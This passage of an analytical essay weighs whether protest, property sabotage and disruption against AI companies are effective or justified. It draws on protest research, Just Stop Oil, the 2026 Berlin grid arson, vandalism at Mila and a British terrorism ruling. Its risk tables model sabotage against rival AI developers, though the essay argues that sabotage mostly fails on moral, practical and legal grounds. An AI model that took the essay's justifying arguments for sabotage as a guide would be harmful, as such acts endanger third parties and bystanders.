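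Places that had riots may have differed from other places in ways that also affected how people voted. Wasow used rainfall to address this problem. Rain keeps crowds off the streets but should not otherwise affect an election held months later, so a difference in voting between wet and dry places probably comes from the rioting. His estimate depends on that assumption, and its range is wide. At the lower end, riots would have reduced the Democratic vote too little to matter except in a close election.

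Wasow thinks protest worked largely through the news. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41 per cent named crime and disorder. Peaceful and violent protests both got plenty of attention, but the coverage focused on rights when police attacked peaceful marchers and on order when protesters fought back. Civil rights leaders planned for this, choosing Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery.

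Other researchers have found that riots can also win concessions. Wasow reports that Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands linked violent protest in Los Angeles to greater support for certain education ballot measures. Richard Fording found that violence by Black Americans led to more welfare spending under some conditions, while several other studies linked unrest to more spending on the police. These findings are compatible with Wasow's, since a frightened government can spend more on both welfare and police, and unrest can affect a local vote on schools differently from a presidential election.

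Enos advised caution about applying Wasow's results today. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics had changed and that the destruction of the 1960s was far greater than anything more recent. The riots are even less comparable to a saboteur damaging a company's machines at night, because they destroyed whole neighbourhoods and killed people. But reporters who cover a destructive protest probably still tend to write about the destruction.

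### Experiments on extreme tactics

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing unlike places, because researchers decide at random who reads about which protest. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six such experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, with 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology news site Psyciencia. The protests described included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when its activists used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Participants tended to think the extreme acts immoral and feel less sympathy for the activists, so they identified less with the movement.

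Sharing the protesters' politics made little difference to how people reacted. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives lost some of their support for anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic's entrance. Liberals reacted similarly to protesters who had stopped Donald Trump's supporters from driving to a rally. So an AI protester can't assume that people who already worry about AI will forgive a blockade.

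The article also describes a pilot study of 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase popular support. The study was small and exploratory, but it gives protesters reason to distrust their own sense of how the public will receive an act, so a protester who says she reasonably believed her act would succeed needs better grounds than her friends' enthusiasm.

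Later experiments agree that disruption makes activists unpopular but disagree about whether it damages their cause:

- **France.** The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 people. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a comparison group. Extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The more extreme the action, the larger the fall.
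- **Australia and Britain.** Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reports two studies by a researcher named Nylund and his colleagues, with 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in the UK. Activists who blockaded property and sprayed paint on it alienated people, but the researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement or for climate action.
- **Mass obstruction.** Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that the public disliked obstruction by climate activists but that it did not significantly change support for their goals. The result was the same when the scenario included vigilantes attacking the protesters.

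The study of 178 students found no significant loss of support, but it may have been too small to detect a slight one. The French experiment deserves the most weight on sabotage because it is the largest of these studies and included damage to infrastructure. However, support was measured straight after participants finished reading, so the fall may not last.

*Feinberg et al., 2020*, a page of personal research notes, includes an important objection to such experiments from James Ozden, who ran a survey on the British climate group Just Stop Oil. He points out that researchers make sure everyone reads about the protest, whereas in real life a peaceful march may get no coverage. If a march wins over 2% of the people who hear of it and a blockade only 1%, but fifty times as many people hear of the blockade, the blockade wins over 25 times as many people.

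Ozden's point holds only if the blockade wins people over. If one in every hundred people who hear of it turns against the cause, a larger audience increases the loss of support. In France, extreme actions reduced support relative to a control group, not just relative to a march. Publicity would help such a protest only if getting the issue on the agenda mattered more than what people concluded about it.

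### How unpopular protesters can help moderate ones

Unpopular protesters may still help their cause through the radical flank effect, on which Malm relies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group. The first group's tactics and aims varied between participants, but everyone read the same description of the moderate group.

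In the experiment on animal rights, some participants read that the first group held marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The radical tactics lowered the first group's average support score from 3.94 to 2.99. They also raised the moderate group's score from 5.01 to 5.25, a gain about a quarter the size of the first group's loss.

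The climate experiment gave a similar result. When the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2. In both experiments the moderates' gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

People judge how extreme a group is partly by comparison. A group that lobbies and marches can look pushy on its own but reasonable beside people throwing stones. Participants who had read about the radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. So a radical act can reduce support for the people who commit it while increasing support for their moderate allies.

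Radical aims did not have the same effect. Moderates won no more support when the other group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year than when it wanted to phase fossil fuels out of cars and heating over fifteen years. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI's call for a temporary pause look reasonable, though Stop AI's methods could.

Simpson and colleagues found no fall in support for climate policy or for animal welfare more broadly. But they acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast, because people read about the two groups one after the other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a petition in June may vaguely remember both as the work of one disruptive group. The French experiment also included a moderate climate group, and the extreme actions did not raise support for it. Until researchers can explain why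 the results differ, protesters shouldn't count on the effect.

The radical flank effect, even where it exists, is an awkward justification for disruptive protest. Protesters who rely on it need the public to think they have gone too far. It also changes people's minds by making moderates look more reasonable in comparison, which gives the public no new reason to believe that AI is dangerous, so it isn't persuasion in the sense that Brownlee and Dworkin meant. The benefit goes to moderates who may have asked the radicals to stop, as PauseAI did with Stop AI's founders.

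### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil campaigned from 2022 to 2025 against new North Sea oil and gas licences. It was a small group that blocked roads and disrupted sporting events, so it resembles Stop AI more closely than the civil rights movement does.

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, a research group, surveyed the same people before and after. In the published data, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden 2023), 1,741 people answered the first survey and 1,415 of them answered the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a journal version of the research in 2024.

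The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and could have raised support for any environmental group. Social Change Lab argues that if news of the conference explained everything, awareness of Just Stop Oil would also have been associated with support for climate policy, whereas it was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policy. That is a reasonable argument, but the campaign probably accounts for only part of the rise. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. People also chose how much news to follow, so those who noticed the protest may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure.

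Support for climate policies rose during the fortnight, but not because people had noticed Just Stop Oil. If anything, those who became more aware of the group tended to become slightly less supportive of the policies, although the difference could easily be due to chance. There were also signs that sceptics became more opposed to climate policies and sympathisers more supportive. The survey is therefore modest evidence that the protests helped moderate groups, but it provides no evidence that they increased support for climate policies.

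Berglund and colleagues examined Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign. The group was very good at getting attention. In April 2023 it got more coverage than Extinction Rebellion, even though Extinction Rebellion's London march was hundreds of times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. But only about 14 per cent of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. When the researchers questioned 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In a separate survey, just 16 per cent viewed it favourably.

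Hostile newspapers were part of the reason. The *Daily Mail* used the term "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles mentioning the group. Yet it wrote warmly about a man who cut down London's traffic-charging cameras with an electric saw. Its editors evidently disliked the climate protesters' cause more than their lawbreaking. AI protesters can't predict from this how the press would treat them, since opposition to AI companies is less clearly divided between left and right.

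Just Stop Oil's campaign may still have influenced what politicians argued about. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after coverage of the group had increased. Public support for banning new licences fell that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025. The Conservative government had used the group to attack Labour, whose policy was to end new licences. Labour won the next election and kept the policy, and Just Stop Oil declared that it had achieved its demand. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether either party would have acted differently without the campaign. They conclude that the campaign was neither effective nor counterproductive in its effect on public opinion about climate policy.

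They are less sure about repression. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they introduced tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. In 2023 only 29 per cent of the public favoured prison for a non-violent protest such as blocking a road, but a 2024 survey that named Just Stop Oil found majority support for its members' harsh sentences. Berglund and colleagues think it unfair to blame protesters for their own repression. They may be right, but a protester weighing the likely effects of her act still has to count a reaction she can foresee, even if others are responsible for it.

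### What local opposition to data centres has achieved

Advanced AI needs data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water. Residents have opposed them mostly by lawful means, such as petitions and lobbying. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

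The $130 billion total includes projects that were delayed as well as blocked, but the headline of The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) leaves out the word "delayed". Data Center Watch does not define a delay in its published summary or say how much of the total was delayed rather than blocked, and it sells the details of individual projects separately. A project that starts six months late could therefore count at full value, the same as one that a town has permanently rejected.

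An earlier report by the same firm, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, did give separate figures. Over two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion. If the proportion was the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked, but the proportion may have changed. The firm also says that the quarter's total roughly matched that of all of 2025, which The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts at $156 billion. A developer who loses in one county may build in another, so blocking a project doesn't necessarily reduce total computing power.

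Opponents also influenced legislators. State politicians filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of imposing a moratorium.

Even on a cautious reading, the residents disrupted the industry's plans far more than Stop AI did by locking OpenAI's doors on a Saturday. But they had the advantage that a new data centre usually needs permission from local officials, who answer to people living nearby. Developers don't need a town council's permission to train a model in an existing building. The residents' success shows that lawful opposition can work where someone has the legal power to refuse permission.

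Residents who oppose data centres mostly object to higher utility bills, water use, noise and the loss of green space, so they succeed if a project moves to another state. For someone who fears extinction from AI, the move buys some time at best. The campaigns may still help that person by bringing AI into local politics and giving legislators a reason to regulate it. But many of the residents would presumably accept a quiet data centre that didn't raise their bills.

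### From mass movements to a few people at a company's door

None of the studies described here tested protest against AI, so applying their results to AI requires judging which of the conditions that produced those results are present.

The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied succeeded partly because so many people took part. When a large part of a population refuses to cooperate, a government may lose its workers, its tax revenue and eventually its soldiers. Thirty protesters in a company's lobby can't exert that kind of pressure. But AI companies depend on a small number of skilled employees, so a mass refusal by engineers would resemble those campaigns more than a blockade by outsiders would.

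Public opinion also affects companies less directly than it affects elected governments. Voters can remove an unpopular minister at the next election, but they can't remove the directors of OpenAI. They can only support a law, stop buying the product or make the company's staff uncomfortable. A protest that improved PauseAI's reputation would still have to lead to legislation before it stopped a training run.

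AI protesters also don't face violent opponents like those whose attacks helped civil rights marchers win sympathy. Willer suggested to Stanford Graduate School of Business that people may forgive extreme tactics against a repressive dictatorship because they see the protesters as striking back at something immoral. Most people don't see a company whose chatbot they use at work as immoral in that way.

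Publicity may do more for AI protesters than for Just Stop Oil, because fewer people have thought about the danger they are protesting against. Climate change was already familiar when Just Stop Oil began, and about four in five Britons in Berglund and colleagues' survey called it an important issue. But a less familiar message is also easier to miss. If most people never learned what Just Stop Oil wanted, despite its name, they may not learn from a chained door that the protesters fear superintelligence.

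The other difference is how well the public can tell groups apart. Social Change Lab expects the radical flank effect to work best in large movements where people can easily distinguish radicals from moderates. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. PauseAI and Stop AI are young, have similar names and share some of their history, and after the attack on Altman's home both had to explain that the suspect had never been a member. A voter who can't tell them apart is more likely to blame PauseAI for Stop AI's actions than to like PauseAI better by comparison.

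## Destroying property to stop a technology, from crop trials to AI

A saboteur can delay a project even if most people dislike her for it, so research on public opinion isn't enough to determine whether sabotage works. She is also responsible for the damage, for how it affects people who relied on what she destroyed, and for what the owner and its competitors do in response.

### Stocking frames, warheads and maize

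Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites broke textile machines in the English Midlands and North. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked on stocking frames for generations, and they mostly smashed the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. Few Luddites objected to machinery as such. Parliament had outlawed trade unions, hardly any of the workers could vote, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitters' trade. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, although Lord Byron used his first speech in the Lords to oppose the bill. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January, three for murdering a mill owner and the others for attacking a mill or for robberies during the unrest.

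The Luddites had a better excuse than most later saboteurs, because they had almost no lawful way to defend their livelihoods. This did not protect them, because the government saw a dispute over wages as a threat to public order. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a similar complaint, but they can vote and form unions, so sabotage would be harder for them to justify.

Activists in the Plowshares movement do too little damage to stop anything. The movement is named after the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. It began in 1980, when the Catholic priest Daniel Berrigan, his brother Philip and six others hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads at a factory in Pennsylvania. Participants typically pour blood, pray and wait for the police. In 2012 Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two companions entered a site in Tennessee where the US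 government stores weapons-grade uranium, painted slogans and chipped a wall. A jury convicted them of sabotage and of damaging government property. A federal appeal court reversed the sabotage conviction in 2015 because prosecutors had not proved that the three intended to interfere with national defence.

The three used damage as a symbol and waited to be arrested, which let a court examine what they meant by it. Chipping a wall is closer to a sit-in than to wrecking a machine, even though the wall and the machine are both property.

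In July 1999 Lord Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, and 27 others cut down part of a field of genetically modified maize in Norfolk. They said they wanted to stop its pollen from contaminating nearby crops. English law gives a defence to people who honestly believe they must damage property to protect other property, and in September 2000 a jury acquitted them of criminal damage.

Many people at the time also feared that genetically modified food would make them ill. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 publications and reported in 2016 that it found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than food from conventional crops. There was somewhat more evidence for environmental worries. In British farm trials published in 2003, fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, though fields of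 modified maize had more.

The acquittal therefore does not show that the danger was real. Melchett's group also destroyed part of a trial, and people eventually learned from trials which fears were justified. Opponents of AI could make the same mistake, because researchers often have to run a powerful model to find out how it misbehaves.

### Five tests for sabotage

Manson and Arridge, who defend some environmental sabotage, both compare it to stopping an attacker. Their arguments suggest five tests:

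1. The owner of the property is doing something wrong, and not merely something unpopular.
2. The damage spares third parties, including people who depend on the property.
3. Sabotage is a last resort.
4. The damage is proportionate to the harm it can be expected to prevent.
5. The act has a reasonable chance of success, which means making people safer and not just breaking a machine.

Arridge explains why the owner must be doing wrong. A rescuer may help anyone in peril, even if nobody caused the peril, but a person becomes liable to defensive harm by threatening others wrongfully. So a saboteur who believes that AI is dangerous must also show that the company is wronging people by building it, which depends on how large the risk is.

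A company might answer that competition leaves it no choice, since a rival would carry on if it stopped. Arridge rejects a similar excuse for oil companies because the largest ones spend heavily on lobbying and so help create the conditions that limit their choices. AI companies lobby too, and they chose to enter the race. But a company that asks for rules binding all developers is less blameworthy than one that fights such rules, even if both keep building in the meantime.

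Sparing third parties requires more than Manson's rule of aiming only at property, because people may depend on the equipment for their safety.

Manson explains last resort with the example of someone about to cut down a tree that others have good reason to protect. They would not be justified in destroying his chainsaw if he would stop when asked. An imminent threat may leave no time to ask, but Manson points out that developers usually plan destructive projects long in advance, when public debate can still change them. The same is true of large AI projects, which take months or years to prepare.

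Manson also counts indirect harms when judging whether sabotage is proportionate. It may encourage copycats with worse aims or give a government an excuse to restrict civil liberties. But he warns against giving public disapproval too much weight, since people have often condemned activists whom later generations admired. He cites some evidence that the public judges environmental sabotage more harshly when green parties are doing well in elections. If that holds for AI, saboteurs could expect little sympathy after an election like the one in November 2026, which strengthened the lawful movement for regulation.

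### The Berlin power cut of January 2026

On 3 January 2026 an arson attack on the electricity grid in south-west Berlin cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that about 10,000 households had power again within a day, but most waited until 7 January. It was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. The Volcano Group, an anarchist network that has claimed attacks on infrastructure since 2011, said it was behind the fire. It objected to fossil fuels, digital surveillance and technologies that use a lot of energy, including AI, so its complaint about AI had little to do with fear of extinction.

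The attack fails the test that the property's owner must have done something wrong. The city of Berlin owns the grid company, which delivers electricity to anyone who pays for it. Its customers wrong nobody by heating their flats in January. If AI companies use too much energy, the fault lies with them or with the governments that allow it.

The attack fails the test of sparing third parties even more clearly. If 10,000 households lost power for one day and 35,000 for about four, it caused roughly 150,000 household-days without electricity. Hospitals had emergency generators, but most people at home did not. The group apologised to poorer and vulnerable residents, saying they were not its intended targets, but expressed little sympathy for villa owners. It later said it would have chosen a warmer season had it known the full consequences. But it could have foreseen that cutting off a district's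 power in midwinter would leave residents cold, and living in a large house does not make rich residents liable to harm.

Berliners have some say in energy policy, although the group also claimed that ordinary people have none. They elect their city's parliament, and in 2023 they voted in a referendum on making the city climate-neutral by 2030. A narrow majority voted yes, but too few people took part for the proposal to pass. The result must have frustrated climate activists, but they had a lawful route and could use it again.

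The attack had almost no chance of reducing AI's energy use, because companies train their largest models elsewhere and data centres generally have their own backup power. Since the attack prevented little or none of the harm the group complained of, it also fails the test of proportionality.

### The broken windows at Mila

In September 2026 a group smashed the windows of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, sprayed graffiti on its walls, and vandalised a nearby building belonging to an AI company. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that one slogan called for people to burn data centres. According to the police's preliminary findings, about ten people took part. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

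The attack caused far less damage than in Berlin, and no one reported an injury, so it was more proportionate and did less harm to third parties. But a slogan about burning buildings can still frighten people who work in them.

Mila is a strange target for anyone who fears superintelligence. University researchers work there, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Some of his colleagues may do research that speeds up the development of dangerous systems, but the vandals would need to say which research they objected to and why. They have not publicly explained themselves, and may have been worried about jobs, data centres or surveillance instead.

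The Montreal group also broke nothing that AI development depends on. Replacing a window doesn't delay an experiment, so the attack makes most sense as a message. The Plowshares activists also damaged property to send a message, but they stayed to explain it and stand trial. The Montreal group left an anonymous threat, which is harder to answer and more likely to be misread. The attack wasn't a last resort either, since sympathetic researchers inside the institute were already making the case for caution.

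Wilkins takes the attack as a sign that people will act for themselves if politicians keep ignoring them. One attack by about ten people, whose motives are unknown, is weak evidence for this. Many more people were petitioning their councils about data centres at the time, and often winning.

### Why delaying one AI developer may not help

A more careful saboteur might avoid homes and research institutes and disable only the equipment of a company building superintelligence. Malm's argument about fossil fuels relies on a feature of climate change that AI lacks, so it supports her less than it appears to.

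Carbon dioxide does harm in proportion to the amount in the air. If sabotage keeps a million tonnes out of the air, the planet warms slightly less, whoever owned the oil. Another company may replace some of the oil, which reduces the benefit, but the replacement is unlikely to do much more harm. Superintelligence is different because the main danger may come from whichever developer builds it first. If sabotage delays one company by six months, another may overtake it, perhaps one that takes less care.

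Sabotaging an AI company can increase the risk of disaster if it helps a more dangerous competitor. Suppose only two companies, A and B, could build superintelligence, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if A builds it first and 20 per cent if B does. If A has a 60 per cent chance of being first, the total risk is 0.6 × 10 per cent plus 0.4 × 20 per cent, or 14 per cent. If a saboteur who fears A damages its equipment and cuts its chance of being first to 40 per cent, the total risk rises to 0.4 × 10 per cent plus 0.6 × 20 per cent, or 16 per cent.

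The result changes if the delay also makes development safer, for instance because researchers use the extra months to learn how to control the systems:

| What happens | A's chance of being first | Risk if A is first | Risk if B is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Sabotage of A | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Sabotage of A, and the delay cuts both risks by a quarter | 40% | 7.5% | 15% | 12% |
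| Sabotage of B instead | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |

In this example, sabotaging A does as much good as harm if the delay cuts both risks by an eighth. Nobody knows whether a real delay would do that. A company might spend the time on safety research, or it might skip tests to catch up with its rival.

Sabotage of B does better in the table, so a defender might say that activists should target the most reckless developer. Activists would need to know which one that is, but outsiders see little of what a company hides, so an honest company may look more dangerous than a secretive one. The most reckless developer may also be in a country where activists can't reach it, while a more cautious one is nearby.

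Private activists must make these judgments without public authority. Some strategists have proposed that governments sabotage rival countries' AI projects, but that is a different question, because a government can claim to act for its citizens and has to answer to other states for its actions.

### Whether a delay would buy time for a law

The saboteur can reasonably reply that she needn't care which company wins the race if the delay gives a legislature time to regulate them all. A law that bound both developers would remove the problem of overtaking, and a few months could matter a great deal if superintelligence were close. By late 2026 Congress had a bipartisan caucus on AI safety and was discussing bills, so she could point to legislation already in preparation.

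But the time she gains depends on how far behind the next developer is. If A is 12 months from superintelligence and B is 15, setting A back two years delays superintelligence by only three months. To gain more, she would have to sabotage B as well, and any other company close behind.

She also has to consider whether sabotage makes a law more likely. Suppose a law would halve the risk and has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time. Without sabotage, that chance lowers the overall risk from 14 to 11.9 per cent. If sabotaging A raises the risk in the absence of a law to 16 per cent, the chance of a law would have to rise to about 51 per cent to bring the overall risk back to 11.9 per cent. If the chance rose only to 40 per cent, the overall risk would be 12.8 per cent, and if it fell to 20 per cent because legislators reacted against the attack, the overall risk would be 14.4 per cent.

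These figures are invented, and different ones would favour the saboteur. If the two companies were equally dangerous, it would do no harm for one to overtake the other, and any delay that helped a law to pass would be useful. But in the French experiment described earlier, damage to infrastructure reduced support for climate policy, so she can't assume that sabotage would help her law to pass. Her reply is persuasive only if she has reason to think that the delay would be long, that a law would follow and that the sabotage would not turn legislators against it.

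### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people sometimes get such judgements wrong, and one person is enough to damage a building. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people with good intentions can each do something that affects everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would do good. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the details. Even if only one of them thinks publishing is for the best, that scientist can publish, and the others can't undo it.

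Suppose that sabotaging an AI company would do more harm than good, and that 1,000 people are considering it, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it justified. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.995^1000). With 100 people, it is about 39 per cent.

The calculation assumes that people judge independently, but those who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes. If all 1,000 reasoned exactly alike, the chance that anyone got it wrong would be just 0.5 per cent, though they would then all be wrong. Many people who think sabotage justified would also never carry it out. The calculation therefore shows that a movement can produce a mistaken attack even if almost everyone in it has sound judgement, and that the risk grows as the movement does, but not that an attack is nearly certain.

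Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity". A person who could act alone should give weight to the restraint of others who could do the same. She can discuss the decision with them and accept the group's view. If discussion is impossible or dangerous, she can ask why she should trust her estimate of the action's value when it may be the most favourable of a thousand. She can also leave the decision to an institution, such as a legislature.

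Dissenters are sometimes right when the people around them are wrong, and someone who hid an escaped slave did not need to wait for her neighbours to agree. But she could see whom she was helping, and her neighbours mostly disagreed with her about the slave's rights, not about whether hiding him would keep him free. Someone who sabotages an AI company relies on a chain of predictions about rivals, safety research and legislators, and there she is most likely to be misled by errors that favour her plan.

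The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If ten companies could build superintelligence and nine thought it too dangerous, the tenth could still build it, so the decision would fall to the company most confident that it was safe. This is a strong argument for a law that binds every developer. It does not justify sabotage, because that decision would also fall to whoever was most confident that it was right.

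### When British law treats damage as terrorism

After a jury convicted the four Palestine Action activists of criminal damage for their raid on the Elbit Systems factory near Bristol in August 2024, a judge had to decide whether the crime had a "terrorist connection", which makes a sentence more severe. Johnson (2026), in *R v Head and others*, explains the test. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, damage to property counts as terrorism if it meets three conditions:

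- it is serious;
- its design is to influence a government or to intimidate the public or a section of it;
- its purpose is to advance a political or ideological cause.

Defence lawyers argued that property damage should count as terrorism only if it also puts people at risk, and the civil liberties group Liberty supported this reading. Johnson rejected it because the Act lists serious damage to property separately from violence and from danger to life or public safety. He added that the word "serious" sets "a very high bar" in a definition of terrorism. He judged that the raid met it because the activists spent more than 20 minutes destroying technical equipment, for which insurers paid out well over £1 million.

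Both sides accepted that the activists wanted to destroy weapons they believed Israel would use unlawfully. Johnson held that this did not make the raid an attempt to influence Israel, since limiting what a government can do is different from influencing its policy. But he was sure that the activists also wanted to pressure the British government and to intimidate people who worked for Elbit and its business partners. He relied partly on the activists' statements that the government did not listen, and on the cameras and matching red boiler suits they used to turn the raid into a performance.

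This reasoning would matter to anyone in Britain who sabotaged an AI company. Someone who only wanted to stop a machine from working could argue that she was trying to limit what the company could do, not to influence the government. If she said she hoped to push Parliament into passing a law, she would give prosecutors evidence for the terrorism finding. Her best moral defence, that delay allows time for a law, could therefore do her the most harm in court. The Act could apply even if she damaged no building, because it also covers serious disruption of an electronic system. The broken windows at Mila would probably not count as serious damage in England.

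### How much the finding added to the sentences

The official guideline for the worst cases of criminal damage goes up to four years in custody. In *R v Charlotte Head and others sentencing remarks*, Johnson (2026) started at five years because the activists had planned the raid for weeks and meant to put the factory out of action. He added two years for aggravating features, including the terrorist connection and the violent break-in, then reduced each sentence, mostly because of the activists' previous good character. He said he would have added more for the terrorist connection if they had intended to injure anyone or had not been trying partly to save civilians in Gaza.

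Charlotte Head and Leona Kamio were sentenced to a little under five years in custody, and Fatema Rajwani to about four and a half. Each also received an extra year on licence, which means supervision after release. Samuel Corner received four years and the same extra year on licence for the damage, plus three years and eight months for hitting a police sergeant with a sledgehammer and fracturing her spine.

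The terrorist connection changed how the activists will serve their sentences, although Rozenberg argues in *Activists, not terrorists* that it made little difference. He is right that it did not turn the conviction into one for a terrorist offence, and it can't have added more than two years, the total increase for all the aggravating features. But Corner must serve at least two thirds of his term for the damage, or 32 months, and may need the Parole Board's approval to leave even then. By comparison, he will serve between a third and a half of his term for the assault, or roughly 15 to 22 months. All four activists must also report to the police under terrorist notification rules for 15 years.

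Courts sometimes treat conscience as mitigation in cases of civil disobedience, but Johnson refused to do so for these four activists. He said that civil disobedients show restraint, recognise that they have broken the law and accept the consequences, and that the four had done none of those things. The lack of restraint is his best reason, because the sledgehammers and the van that they drove through a loading bay door are hard to reconcile with civil disobedience. Their denial of guilt should not have counted much against them, since Rawls would let a civil disobedient argue in court that her act was lawful.

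The raid also shows how easily a plan to damage property can end in injury. Johnson accepted that the activists did not intend to strike any guards when they entered. But they knew guards would be there, and he called it naive to expect no confrontation. Anyone planning to break into an occupied building has to count the risk of injury when judging whether the action is proportionate, even if they hope to meet nobody.

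### The German investigation

German federal prosecutors confirmed on 6 January 2026 that they had opened a terrorism investigation into the Berlin fire. Under German law, arson and the disruption of public services can be grounds for prosecuting members of a terrorist group, but only if the group intends, for instance, to seriously intimidate the population or coerce the authorities, and its acts can seriously damage a state. Prosecutors who use this law have to prove that a group exists and who belongs to it, whereas a British judge can find a terrorist connection when someone acts alone.

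A court may never hear the case. Computer Weekly reports that police had never identified or arrested anyone for the Volcano Group's attacks. A later statement from people who said they belonged to the original 2011 group also cast doubt on who speaks for it. Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, called the fire terrorism within days, but an investigation alone does not establish that it was.

The word "terrorism" fits Berlin better than Bristol in one respect, because the fire left tens of thousands of people in the cold. But the group said afterwards that it had not meant to harm ordinary residents. If a court believed that, prosecutors would have to show some other terrorist aim, such as coercing the authorities.

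### Objections to the terrorism label

Critics of the British ruling object first to the breadth of the law. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, has called the test of serious property damage "clearly very wide". Johnson agreed that the test is broad but said that only Parliament can narrow it. That is a good reason for a judge to apply the law as it stands, but it doesn't show that the law is wise. Amnesty International told Melley that treating criminal damage as terrorism sets a dangerous precedent.

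Manson objects that the label equates wrecking machines with bombing civilians, and this objection applies to the British ruling too. Someone could reply that attacks on property can be terrifying, as a power cut in January was. That reply supports using the label where the damage endangers or frightens the public, which is close to what Liberty proposed.

The lawyer Michael Mansfield objects that no jury decided whether the Bristol activists had acted as terrorists. Rozenberg answers that judges routinely decide how serious a crime was, and that the defendants themselves asked the court to keep the terrorism ruling from the jury. Rozenberg is right about ordinary procedure, but a finding that requires someone to report to the police for 15 years resembles a second conviction, and it would be fairer to let a jury decide the facts behind it.

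The activists also dispute the finding itself and announced their challenge in September, according to *Four Palestine Action activists to appeal against terrorism sentences* (Shehadi, 2026). Their solicitor, Simon Natas, says that they meant to destroy weapons, not to influence the government or intimidate anyone. Jewish News' *Palestine Action activists who damaged defence firm seek to challenge sentences* reports that the case is thought to be the first in which a British court found that criminal damage had a terrorist connection. Natas has defended protesters for more than 15 years and says that nobody involved in his earlier cases would have imagined such a finding. Johnson's distinction between destroying weapons and influencing policy gives the appeal some support, but the activists' own complaints about the government count against it.

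The label can also affect people who have damaged nothing. In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, partly because of the Bristol raid, though the group had been legal at the time of the raid. Melley reports that police arrested more than 1,600 people for protesting in support of the group between July and September. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in June and found the ban "justified and proportionate", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). If members of an AI protest group carried out a similar raid in Britain, the government could ban the group, and supporters who had only held placards could become criminals for continuing to support it.

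## Violence against the people who build AI

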